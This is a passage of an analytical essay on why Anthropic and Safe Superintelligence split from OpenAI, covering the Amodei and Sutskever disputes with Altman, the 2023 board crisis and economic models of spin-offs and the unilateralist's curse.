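OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in friendly terms on 29 December 2020. It thanked him for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said his new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to working with the new company for years to come, and Amodei had told colleagues that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. Both sides had reason to be polite, because lawyers were still settling the terms or had only just finished. Nobody gave a public reason for the break at the time.

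Over the next few years, the common explanation for the split became a disagreement over safety and scaling. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, and that scale was not enough without work on safety. These beliefs explain what the group had in common better than why they left, because OpenAI's leaders also believed in scale and said they believed in safety. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei denied the widespread assumption that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal. He pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and said he cared about how a company went about it. The timing partly supports him, since he stayed for about 17 months after the deal.

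An unnamed person who spoke with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted both Altman and Brockman at the time. Amodei himself told Perrigo only that he and his co-founders trusted each other, and would not say whether he had trusted anyone else at OpenAI. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, a source for an article on Altman's leadership by Fortune (2025), reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Hao also reports that the dissenters thought Altman had let them believe they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 until it was too late to change either. She concludes that the dispute really was about safety, but also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI was developed.

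Amodei confirmed the distrust in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says that he and OpenAI had disagreed about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he could not carry on because he felt that he could not trust someone, that their values were not what they claimed, and that they were dishonest. He did not name Altman in that answer, but the question was about OpenAI and few listeners can have doubted whom he meant. Business Today reported the interview as a story about safety and governance, even though Amodei had said that disagreement about safety was not enough to make him leave.

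OpenAI's leaders have not accepted this description. Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that an internal investigation cleared him of similar accusations after the board briefly removed him in 2023. That investigation concerned later events, so it is little evidence of what happened in 2018 or 2020.

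The main claims differ a good deal in how well anyone outside can check them:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Amodei helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-led OpenAI's research | OpenAI's public statement, December 2020 |
| Altman offered him equal publicity in return for not running down other people's projects | Altman's email to the board, November 2019, which Hagey and Jin quote |
| Altman made promises in 2018 that pulled against each other | People whom Hagey and Jin do not name |
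| Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting, then denied naming his source | People whom Hagey and Jin do not name |
| Altman let dissenters think they could still change the Microsoft deal | Hao's reporting, with no named witness on this point |
| Amodei distrusted both Altman and Brockman in 2020 | One unnamed person who spoke to Perrigo |
| Amodei left because he could not trust the people he worked with | Amodei, on the record, June 2026 |

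Amodei's 2026 statement carries weight because he made it under his own name, but he did so more than five years later and as a competitor. In 2024 he had told Perrigo that Anthropic was not casting itself as the good guys. By early 2026, according to Hagey and Jin, the company's internal brand strategy was to present itself as the "healthy alternative", and Amodei had compared OpenAI with tobacco companies in messages to colleagues. An accusation of dishonesty served that strategy, but he probably did not invent it for that purpose, since Perrigo's source had described the same distrust two years earlier.

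People outside Amodei's circle later reached a similar view of Altman. Fortune, again drawing on Hao, reports that OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and that Sutskever said Altman should not have his finger on the button. Sutskever had no obvious reason to take Amodei's side, since Amodei had once made it a condition that Sutskever not run the company. But Sutskever's complaint was not fully independent of Murati's. He testified in 2025 that most of his evidence had come from her.

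Some of the grievances in the *Journal*'s account, such as a colleague's exclusion from a meeting with Obama, have nothing to do with safety. The promises of 2018 are relevant to safety because an AI company's safety rules are largely promises by its leaders about what they will do later, under pressure. An executive who thinks the chief executive tells different people different things has reason to doubt all of those promises. Distrust and personal injury therefore overlap here, and hurt feelings are not evidence that the worry about safety was a pretence. The Decoder notes that Hagey herself finds plenty of support for the safety explanation.

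If the *Journal*'s sources are right, Amodei's terms for staying at OpenAI were a direct line to the board and distance from Brockman. Neither term concerned testing or the release of models. They would have given him independence from Altman, which he might have wanted because he had stopped believing Altman's assurances or because he wanted Altman's job. An episode in 2023 is consistent with both motives. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI after the board fired Altman. The merger might have put Amodei in charge of both companies.

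Money is a weaker explanation for the founders' departure than their later wealth suggests. Fortune put the seven founders' combined stake at $200 billion in 2026, but in December 2020 they were giving up senior posts at a company with a rich backer for one that had no product. There is little public evidence of why the founders other than Amodei left. They may have distrusted Altman as much as Amodei did, or simply trusted Amodei more. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock", because the scaling laws meant that every year of delay would make a frontier lab more expensive to start. This explains their haste and shows that they intended to compete at the frontier from the beginning.

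### The argument for founding another lab

The founders needed a reason to build a competitor beyond wanting to leave OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues have since argued for that decision from three premises, each of which has its own critics.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this group builds it. Amodei told Perrigo that the components are simple and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". The dispute over what would have happened without Anthropic, or without OpenAI before it, turns on this premise.
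2. Safety research needs frontier models. What the dangers are is in Amodei's view "an empirical question", and he thinks that answering it means building and studying powerful systems. Critics dispute whether a safety group has to train such models itself, and take on the investors and customers who pay for them, when it might study models that others have built.
3. A lab at the frontier can influence the others. Amodei told Chang that rivals follow partly from admiration, as when another lab takes up a line of research it likes, and partly because they will look bad if they do not. The dispute over whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raised standards elsewhere turns on this premise. So does the charge that Anthropic's products influenced rivals in the other direction, by making them hurry.
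4. Therefore people who take the danger seriously should build a frontier lab.

Even if all three premises are true, a new lab could still do net harm if the extra competition reduces safety more than the lab's research and example improve it. Critics quoted anonymously by Perrigo make this objection, granting that Anthropic does important safety research but saying its frontier models heighten competitive pressure. In the Chang interview, Amodei put the chance of a collapse of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent and argued that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. He may be right, but no one has a way of testing his estimate.

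The same three premises could also have been a case for staying at OpenAI, which in 2020 was itself a frontier lab with a safety team and influence over the field. To justify leaving, the founders also had to distrust OpenAI's leaders. They had to believe that those leaders would misuse their position and that they themselves would not, even once they needed billions of dollars to stay at the frontier. Arguments about Anthropic's investors, and about the trust that appoints part of its board, are about whether Anthropic's founders would misuse their own position.

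It is unclear how much of this the founders had worked out when they left. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, among which he counted OpenAI, hope to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI directly. He thought the best mixture was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. OpenAI's announcement that the new project would lean towards research fits that plan. By 2024 the emphasis had shifted a long way, and Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "in business that a safer technology makes more money". On that view the company exerts its influence by selling products, so commercial success counts towards the mission rather than being the smaller part of it.

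### The founders' part in scaling GPT

The sharpest criticism of the founders is that, before leaving OpenAI, they had done more than almost anyone to bring about the powerful AI they said was coming anyway. According to Hao, Amodei was the one who insisted on speed. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number, and he wanted to use all of them on GPT-3. Some colleagues wanted to grow the models gradually, which they considered more scientific and predictable. Amodei prevailed, with support from Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. OpenAI then published how it had built the model and how performance grew with size, so any company with enough money could see what it would need to buy to do the same.

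According to Hao, Amodei had argued at the time that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that it would be ahead of less careful developers and could use the lead to make the model safe. He also made an early form of the argument that safety research needs frontier models. His team was teaching AI systems to follow human preferences by having people rate their behaviour, and had begun with simple tasks such as backflips in a simulated world. He told Hao in 2019 that to extend this to human values, they needed a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about them.

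According to Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI in the same period, people there also commonly argued that if developers held back while chips got cheaper and more plentiful, someone would eventually scale up all at once, and the world would face a sudden jump instead of a series of smaller steps. Christiano has since written that this effect was probably real. But demand from AI labs also gives chipmakers a reason to produce more chips, and a developer who does not care about safety could make the same argument.

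A lead is useful for safety only if the lab keeps its methods to itself and can decide when to release. The defence based on a lead failed because OpenAI published the methods in 2020 and began selling access to the model within months. If Hao's sources are right that Altman had misled the dissenters about that release, Amodei's plan depended on someone he could not rely on, which would excuse Amodei's intentions more than his judgement.

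None of this settles whether founding Anthropic was a mistake. Whatever part the founders had played in it, by December 2020 GPT-3 existed and the method for building it was public, and they had to decide what to do next. Someone could regret the scaling of GPT-3 and still think that by 2021 it had become true that AI was coming anyway, partly because of that work. The history is stronger evidence against the belief that a careful group can build the most capable models first and keep control of what follows. Anthropic's founders had already acted on that belief once at OpenAI, which they did not run. At Anthropic they handled release differently at first, holding back Claude in 2022, but they kept scaling.

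## Safe Superintelligence: founded to avoid products and competition

Ilya Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for more than three years after Anthropic's founders left. He was its chief scientist and sat on its board, so when he lost trust in Sam Altman, he could try to remove Altman, an option Dario Amodei never had. The attempt failed in November 2023. Sutskever left in May 2024 and launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

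### Sutskever's case against Altman

Most of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit. In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, posted by a LessWrong user as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written in 2023 for OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, fearing that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Greg Brockman.

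Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he said at the trial in May 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

The memo mixed safety with office politics. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati, then the technology chief, about a legal opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the board that reviewed new models. He also complained about his own position, writing that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Amodei had earlier wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing when he should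 have refused outright. This last complaint fits what Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources said about Altman's dealings with Amodei, although Sutskever was on the other side of that quarrel.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, challenged Sutskever's reliance on Murati. He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had repeated a story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour without checking it, and it had not occurred to him to speak to the people the memo named as witnesses. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

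Murati later gave evidence about what appears to be the same episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn statement that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. Her account is first-hand, unlike the earlier complaint, but it is still one person's word, and she now runs a competing lab, Thinking Machines. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also described Musk as "creating chaos" among the company's executives.

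*There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put the accusations of dishonesty to Altman in court, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended Altman more directly, saying he had been "forthright with me and the other board members", according to AP. But Taylor joined the board after the crisis, so he could speak from experience only about Altman's later conduct.

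### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner testified, AP reports, that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The alliance behind the vote was recent. Toner had published an article criticising OpenAI that October. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point told Altman he supported removing her.

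Brockman resigned at once. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case.

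Three days after the vote to fire Altman, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in it. He also signed the employees' petition for Altman's return, which he described at the trial as a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He said he had believed the company would otherwise be destroyed. He therefore regretted the consequences of the firing, but he has not withdrawn the complaints that led to it.

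Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Microsoft's Nadella testified that nobody had given him a clear explanation and called the episode "amateur city". A better-prepared board might have kept the staff on its side. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last once the employees and Microsoft opposed it.

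### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever also led OpenAI's Superalignment safety team with Jan Leike. The company set up the team in July 2023. Training on people's ratings stops working when a model is so capable that people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and the team was looking for methods that would still work. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by that date.

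Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and accused OpenAI of breaking the promise about compute, Hetzner (2024) reports in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*. He said he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI then disbanded the team, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*.

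Sutskever has not publicly complained about the team's resources in this way, but others have. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that after ChatGPT's success OpenAI turned towards products and left him and his team with fewer resources for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources spent on safety, while people like Altman, who were interested in profits, did not. Leike is a better witness than Hinton because he ran the team, whereas Hinton is Sutskever's friend and a critic of the industry, and never worked at OpenAI.

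### Whether distrust led to the new company

Sutskever's distrust of Altman in 2023 is well documented, but he has never said that it was why he founded SSI. When asked in his deposition why he left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". He said SSI's purpose was to do "a new and different kind of research". According to Nolan, he had earlier spoken of having identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on".

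His farewell message in May 2024 went further and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Taken at face value, this contradicts the memo he had written about Altman only months before, but there are reasons to discount it. Hetzner reports that OpenAI had agreements under which departing employees would lose their vested shares if they criticised it. It is not known whether Sutskever signed one, but anyone in his position had an incentive to be polite. Reuters put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers for the deposition.

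Sutskever's sworn answers are harder to discount. He confirmed under oath that he had called Altman a habitual liar, yet in the same deposition he still said he left because of a research idea. If he had been protecting his shares, he would more likely have softened the accusation than his reason for leaving.

Coverage of the launch often gave a motive that the founders had not stated. In its opening statement, Safe Superintelligence named no rival and said only that its business model insulated "safety, security, and progress" from "short-term commercial pressures". OODA Loop nonetheless described the announcement as calling out the pressures on teams at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* quotes an analyst who liked the joke that the company sounded like "OpenAI Original". Globes presents the 2023 dispute at OpenAI as ideological,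 between a scientist who saw the company as a non-profit and a chief executive who wanted a business.

Sutskever's testimony does not support that last version well. He told the court that OpenAI's mission "is larger than its nonprofit or for-profit structure", according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*, and that he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. His memo was about lying and mismanagement. He may well have disliked product deadlines, since he founded a company without any, but that does not show he thought OpenAI's leaders were dangerous.

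The most likely explanation combines the two. Sutskever had an idea he wanted to pursue, and after November 2023 he had no board seat and little prospect of directing OpenAI's research under Altman, whom he had tried to fire. If he had trusted Altman, he might have pursued the idea at OpenAI. This is an inference, whereas Amodei has said outright that he left because he could not trust someone.

By 2025 Sutskever's doubts extended well beyond Altman. He said in the deposition, without exempting the head of SSI, that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing among such people will be like choosing among politicians. He thought it would be very hard for "a saint" to reach that position, but worth trying.

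### The straight-shot plan

SSI called itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Most frontier labs release a model, use the revenue and publicity to pay for more chips, train the next model, and repeat. SSI intended to skip these releases and rely on investors' money until its superintelligence was ready. Sutskever and his co-founders argued that this would spare them "management overhead or product cycles" and let them "scale in peace".

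The plan removes one source of haste. A lab without customers has no launch date to meet and no market share to lose, so it can spend an extra six months on a safety problem. It can also use its staff and chips for research instead of serving users.

The founders still planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Safety and capability have no common scale, so the promise to keep safety ahead can limit the speed of development only if there is a way to test it. In the statement, the founders did not specify what evidence would show that safety had fallen behind, who would judge it, or whether work would then stop. SSI may have such rules internally, but outsiders have only the founders' word, the kind of assurance Sutskever had stopped accepting from Altman.

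SSI's plan for a single release would also give it less chance to learn from public use. A lab that sells a series of models learns from each one how people misuse it and where its safeguards fail. SSI would have to find those failures in private, and its first public test would be of the most powerful system it had ever built.

### A competitor that outsiders cannot observe

SSI was secretive even by the industry's standards. JNS reports that in early 2025 SSI had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. One person told the *Journal* that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the office.

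For a race, this secrecy has effects in both directions. SSI took no customers from anyone and, unlike OpenAI with GPT-3, published no methods that others could copy, so the most obvious ways in which a new lab hurries its rivals were absent. On the other hand, a rival that believes the first lab to reach superintelligence will have a decisive advantage has to guess how close SSI is. Silence gives it very little to go on. In the usual rule for revising a belief on new evidence,

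odds after the silence = odds before × P(silence | close) / P(silence | far)

where "close" and "far" refer to SSI's distance from superintelligence, and P(silence | close) is the probability that SSI would publish nothing if it were close. For a lab that normally shows its progress, two quiet years suggest that there is little to show. The fraction is then well below 1 and the odds fall. SSI had said from the start that it would release nothing before the end, so it would be silent in either case, and the fraction is near 1. A rival that began by giving SSI a one in twenty chance of being close would have almost no reason to lower it. Sutskever's reputation probably made many people start with a higher figure than they would have given another company of 20.

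Outsiders can also look at who joins SSI, who leaves and who invests, but these signals are easy to misread. Rumours in August 2026 showed how little information people had. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced that he had access to what would be the year's most important model, but did not name it. Within hours people had decided it was Sutskever's, partly because Casado's firm had invested in SSI. The commentator Andrew Curran added that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends, but he said this was unverified.

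Globes relayed a more specific version, in which SSI's model could update its own parameters while reading a document. If true, this would matter for safety as well as capability, because a month after release the model would no longer be the one that was tested. Globes cites unnamed experts who think such a model should be safer. Neither claim can be checked without access to the model.

The same secrecy would also hide good behaviour from competitors. If SSI stopped for six months because its safety work had fallen behind, they would not know and so could not follow its example.

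### How the plan changed

The first setback was the loss of a founder. Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors* says that Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in mid-2025, was turned down, and then recruited its chief executive, Gross. In a message of 3 July 2025, reproduced in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever said that Gross had left on 29 June and that he himself was now chief executive. He mentioned rumours of "companies looking to acquire us" without naming any, but The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"* names Meta as the likely one.

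SSI's refusal kept the company independent, but Gross still took what he knew to Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, which was competing for the same researchers. How much that helped Meta is unclear, since Gross's background was in start-ups and investing and SSI's technical team already reported to Sutskever. His departure might also suggest that SSI was not close to succeeding, because a founder who expected superintelligence within months would have had a strong reason to stay.

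In November 2025 Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that SSI might abandon the straight shot and release something earlier. He gave two main reasons. The first was practical, since superintelligence might take a long time. The second was safety, since a gradual release would let the world get used to powerful AI and prepare for it, and would give the developer feedback on how safe and robust its system was.

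In giving the second reason, Sutskever concedes the main argument for the approach that SSI had set out to avoid. OpenAI has long defended releasing models in stages on similar grounds. If Sutskever is right, a lab that works in isolation protects itself from commercial pressure but loses information it needs to make its system safe. If SSI releases intermediate models to get that information, it will have users, be compared with rivals, and probably face some of the same deadlines.

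He also explained in the interview why he thought a small company could compete. According to 机器之心, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought more data, parameters and compute would still bring progress but were unlikely to repeat the transformation of the previous decade. He believed a basic weakness of current models was that they generalise much worse than people, meaning they cope less well with situations unlike those in their training. He thought fixing this would take new ideas, which a lab with fewer chips than OpenAI might find first.

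Sutskever told staff and investors in July 2025, "We have the compute," but SSI still needed more chips. On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced an agreement to increase SSI's compute about tenfold using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. SiliconANGLE quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with his view that ideas come first, since a good idea also has to work at scale. SSI has not disclosed how much compute it had before, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase brings it level with the leading labs.

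Nvidia also invested in SSI after what the two companies called rare access to SSI's research. This is the closest thing to an outside assessment of SSI's work, but it is a poor one. Nvidia makes money when labs buy its chips, and Globes expects SSI to spend much of the investment on them. Neither company has said that Nvidia examined the research for safety rather than promise.

By then SSI also looked less protected from commercial pressure. Globes reported in August 2026 that investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of the investors, Gavin Baker, said publicly that SSI would launch its first model within days, but that time passed without a known release. On 22 October Singh still quoted SSI's website as promising one product, a safe superintelligence.

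## Why distrust ended in a new company and not in something else

Most people who distrust their employer do not start a rival to it. Founding a frontier lab is rare even among researchers who think AI could cause a catastrophe, because the founders have to meet five conditions at once:

1. They believe very powerful AI is near enough for it to matter who is ahead now.
2. They believe nobody can stop it, so that refusing to build it only leaves the work to others.
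3. They distrust every developer that might employ them instead.
4. They are confident that they would do better under the same pressures.
5. They can find enough skilled colleagues and enough money.

Suppose 200 researchers were worried about their employers, and each of the five conditions held for half of them, independently of the others. About six would then meet all five. The conditions are probably not independent, since someone who thinks AI is near may also find it harder to imagine anyone stopping it, so the number could be higher. Six people are enough to found a company, so a lab can appear even if nearly everyone with the same worry decides against starting one.

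Anthropic's founders most clearly met all five conditions. OpenAI's founders were less sure that AI was near. Musk feared that DeepMind might soon succeed, while Sutskever thought the whole field still lacked key ideas. For SSI, the doubtful condition is distrust, because Sutskever has never given it as his reason for founding the company.

### When one condition is missing

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, yet he stayed at DeepMind for more than a decade after Google bought it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had tried for years to get more legal independence from Google, and failed. Legg presumably did not distrust Google enough to leave. As a founder, he also had more say over the work than most worried employees have.

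Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, campaigned instead of founding a rival lab. He expected AGI soon and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it arrived. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. He and other current and former employees of AI companies then published an open letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. He agreed with Anthropic's founders about how near AGI was and about OpenAI's leaders, but a campaign makes sense only if somebody can still change the course of events. He would also have found it hard to raise a billion dollars, since he was not known for building large models.

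Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and was working on safety at Anthropic within weeks. His distrust of OpenAI did not extend to every developer, so he had no need to found a company. A safety-focused lab may therefore keep some people from starting new companies by giving them somewhere else to work, although Sutskever still started SSI in June, when Anthropic already existed.

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026, when he resigned and left the field. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril and said he hoped to study poetry. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. Someone who believes this has little reason to expect that a lab he founded would behave better.

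### Spin-offs in cars and microchips

Employees were leaving to found competitors, which economists call spin-offs, long before anyone worried about AGI. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) found that in many innovative industries a fifth or more of new entrants were spin-offs, and that they usually did better than other start-ups. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), by the same economists, summarised research on the American car industry. Senior engineers and managers founded nine of that industry's 13 leading spin-offs after disagreeing with their employer about which cars to make or how to run the firm.

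Older theories held that employees hide a good idea from their employer, or take away what they have learned and copy it. Klepper and Thompson objected that the employer often knew exactly what the idea was and did not want it. In their model, a firm tries to choose a strategy as close as possible to an unknown best one. Each manager has an opinion, and the firm follows a weighted average of all of them. A manager expects the firm to be worth

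A − σ − Δ²

where A is its value under a perfect strategy, σ is the manager's own uncertainty, and Δ is the gap between the strategy the manager favours and the one the firm follows. The manager leaves to found a firm once

Δ² ≥ k

where k is the cost of founding one.

For example, suppose a manager would put the best strategy at 10 on a scale and all her colleagues would put it at 0. If her opinion counts for a fifth of the total, the firm settles on 2, and she sees a loss of 64, the square of the gap of 8. If it counts for three fifths, the firm settles on 6, the gap is 4, and the loss is 16. If founding a company costs 40, she leaves in the first case and stays in the second, though her beliefs are the same. In the real industries, spin-offs clustered around takeovers and the arrival of new chief executives, which Klepper and Thompson attribute partly to existing managers losing influence.

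The sequence of AI labs closely resembles the history of Silicon Valley. In 1957 eight senior employees left the company run by William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, after quarrels about his management and about silicon transistors. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which became a leader of the industry and eventually produced 24 spin-offs. Two of these appeared in 1961 because Fairchild's head of research, Gordon Moore, had not seen the full potential of integrated circuits. According to Chip History's *Intel's Birth*, Moore turned down his colleague Robert Noyce's proposal to leave and start a company in January 1968, saying he had the best job in the industry, but agreed that May as Fairchild's problems grew. Klepper and Thompson list conflict with management and technical frustration as the motives for founding Intel. Intel then lost engineers to new companies too.

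Amodei's career at OpenAI resembles Moore's at Fairchild. Amodei overruled colleagues who wanted to scale GPT-3 more gradually, then left when he could not get the authority he wanted. On this theory, he demanded to report directly to the board because he wanted more say in OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI might have kept him by agreeing. SSI also fits the theory, since Sutskever left OpenAI within months of losing his board seat. OpenAI's own founding fits badly, because although Sutskever came from Google, Altman and Musk did not work there and had no say in its strategy to lose.

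The comparison also weakens the case that fear of catastrophe was necessary, because the chip founders produced a similar line of companies without claiming that their old employers might end civilisation. Ordinary disagreement is enough if k, the cost of starting a company, is low, and investors have made it very low for well-known researchers by backing them without a product.

Klepper and Thompson cannot tell from their model whether the people who leave are right, because it assumes that the dissident has better information than her colleagues, who fail to recognise it. They admit that the success of spin-offs is therefore "virtually built into the model". In other work, they obtained disagreements by assuming that everybody is overconfident, and an overconfident manager would leave in the same way. They also deliberately left out any effect of the new firm on its parent.

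That omission matters more for AI than for microchips. When the manager in the example leaves, her old firm moves from 2 to 0, further from what she thinks best. A chip designer can ignore this because she only has to make her own company work, but a researcher who fears what OpenAI will build has to count it as a reason to stay. The two economists thought spin-offs might be good for society because other firms copy their successful ideas, but copying makes things worse if the idea is a quicker route to a dangerous system.

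### How the most optimistic judge decides for everyone

The spin-off model is about disagreement inside one firm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider many people who could each take a step that affects everybody. They all want what is best for the world but disagree about how good the step would be. If each acts on their own judgment, the person with the most favourable opinion of the step decides for everyone.

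Suppose five groups could each found a frontier lab, and one more lab would do harm, with a value of −1. The groups estimate its value at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. Their average estimate is −0.94, which is close to the true value. But the fifth group founds the lab because its own estimate is positive, and the other four don't prevent this by choosing not to found one.

Bostrom and colleagues work out how often this happens. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, a single group will wrongly see a positive value about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one of N groups does so is

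P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

which comes to about 29 per cent for two groups, 50 per cent for four, and 82 per cent for ten. Nobody has to be selfish or biased towards acting. More people able to act is enough.

To counter the curse, they propose that people be less willing to act alone. People could share their reasoning, take a majority vote, or defer to an existing institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together, and the pause held until their conference the following year. People who cannot consult each other should require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. If the values of initiatives are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and errors are the same size, the best rule for four people is to act only on an estimate above 1. The group with an estimate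 of +0.3 would then have held back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, stresses that people who understand their own fallibility can correct for the curse, so it does not afflict every group of agents.

Founding a lab differs from this model because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Anthropic's founders based their case on the claim that a lab run by them would be safer than others. But a similar problem arises if many groups consider founding a lab because they think themselves trustworthy, since those who overrate themselves most are the most likely to go ahead. This is a reason to discount Amodei's estimate that Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe more than it raises it, even if he made it honestly.

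The founders' errors were probably correlated. They moved in the same small circle and read many of the same arguments, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence that they were right than agreement among ten strangers would be. Each lab also needed staff and investors, who could partly check the founders' judgment by refusing to join or fund it. But investors who expect a return may fund a lab that someone concerned only with the common good would reject.

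Critics of the curse argue from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on a point Bostrom and colleagues concede, that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, though a vote among officials with access to them would almost certainly have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have been useful mainly because earlier societies discouraged it too strongly. It is hard to argue that the discouragement is still strong in AI, where investors pay people to break away.

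### Precautions that look like threats

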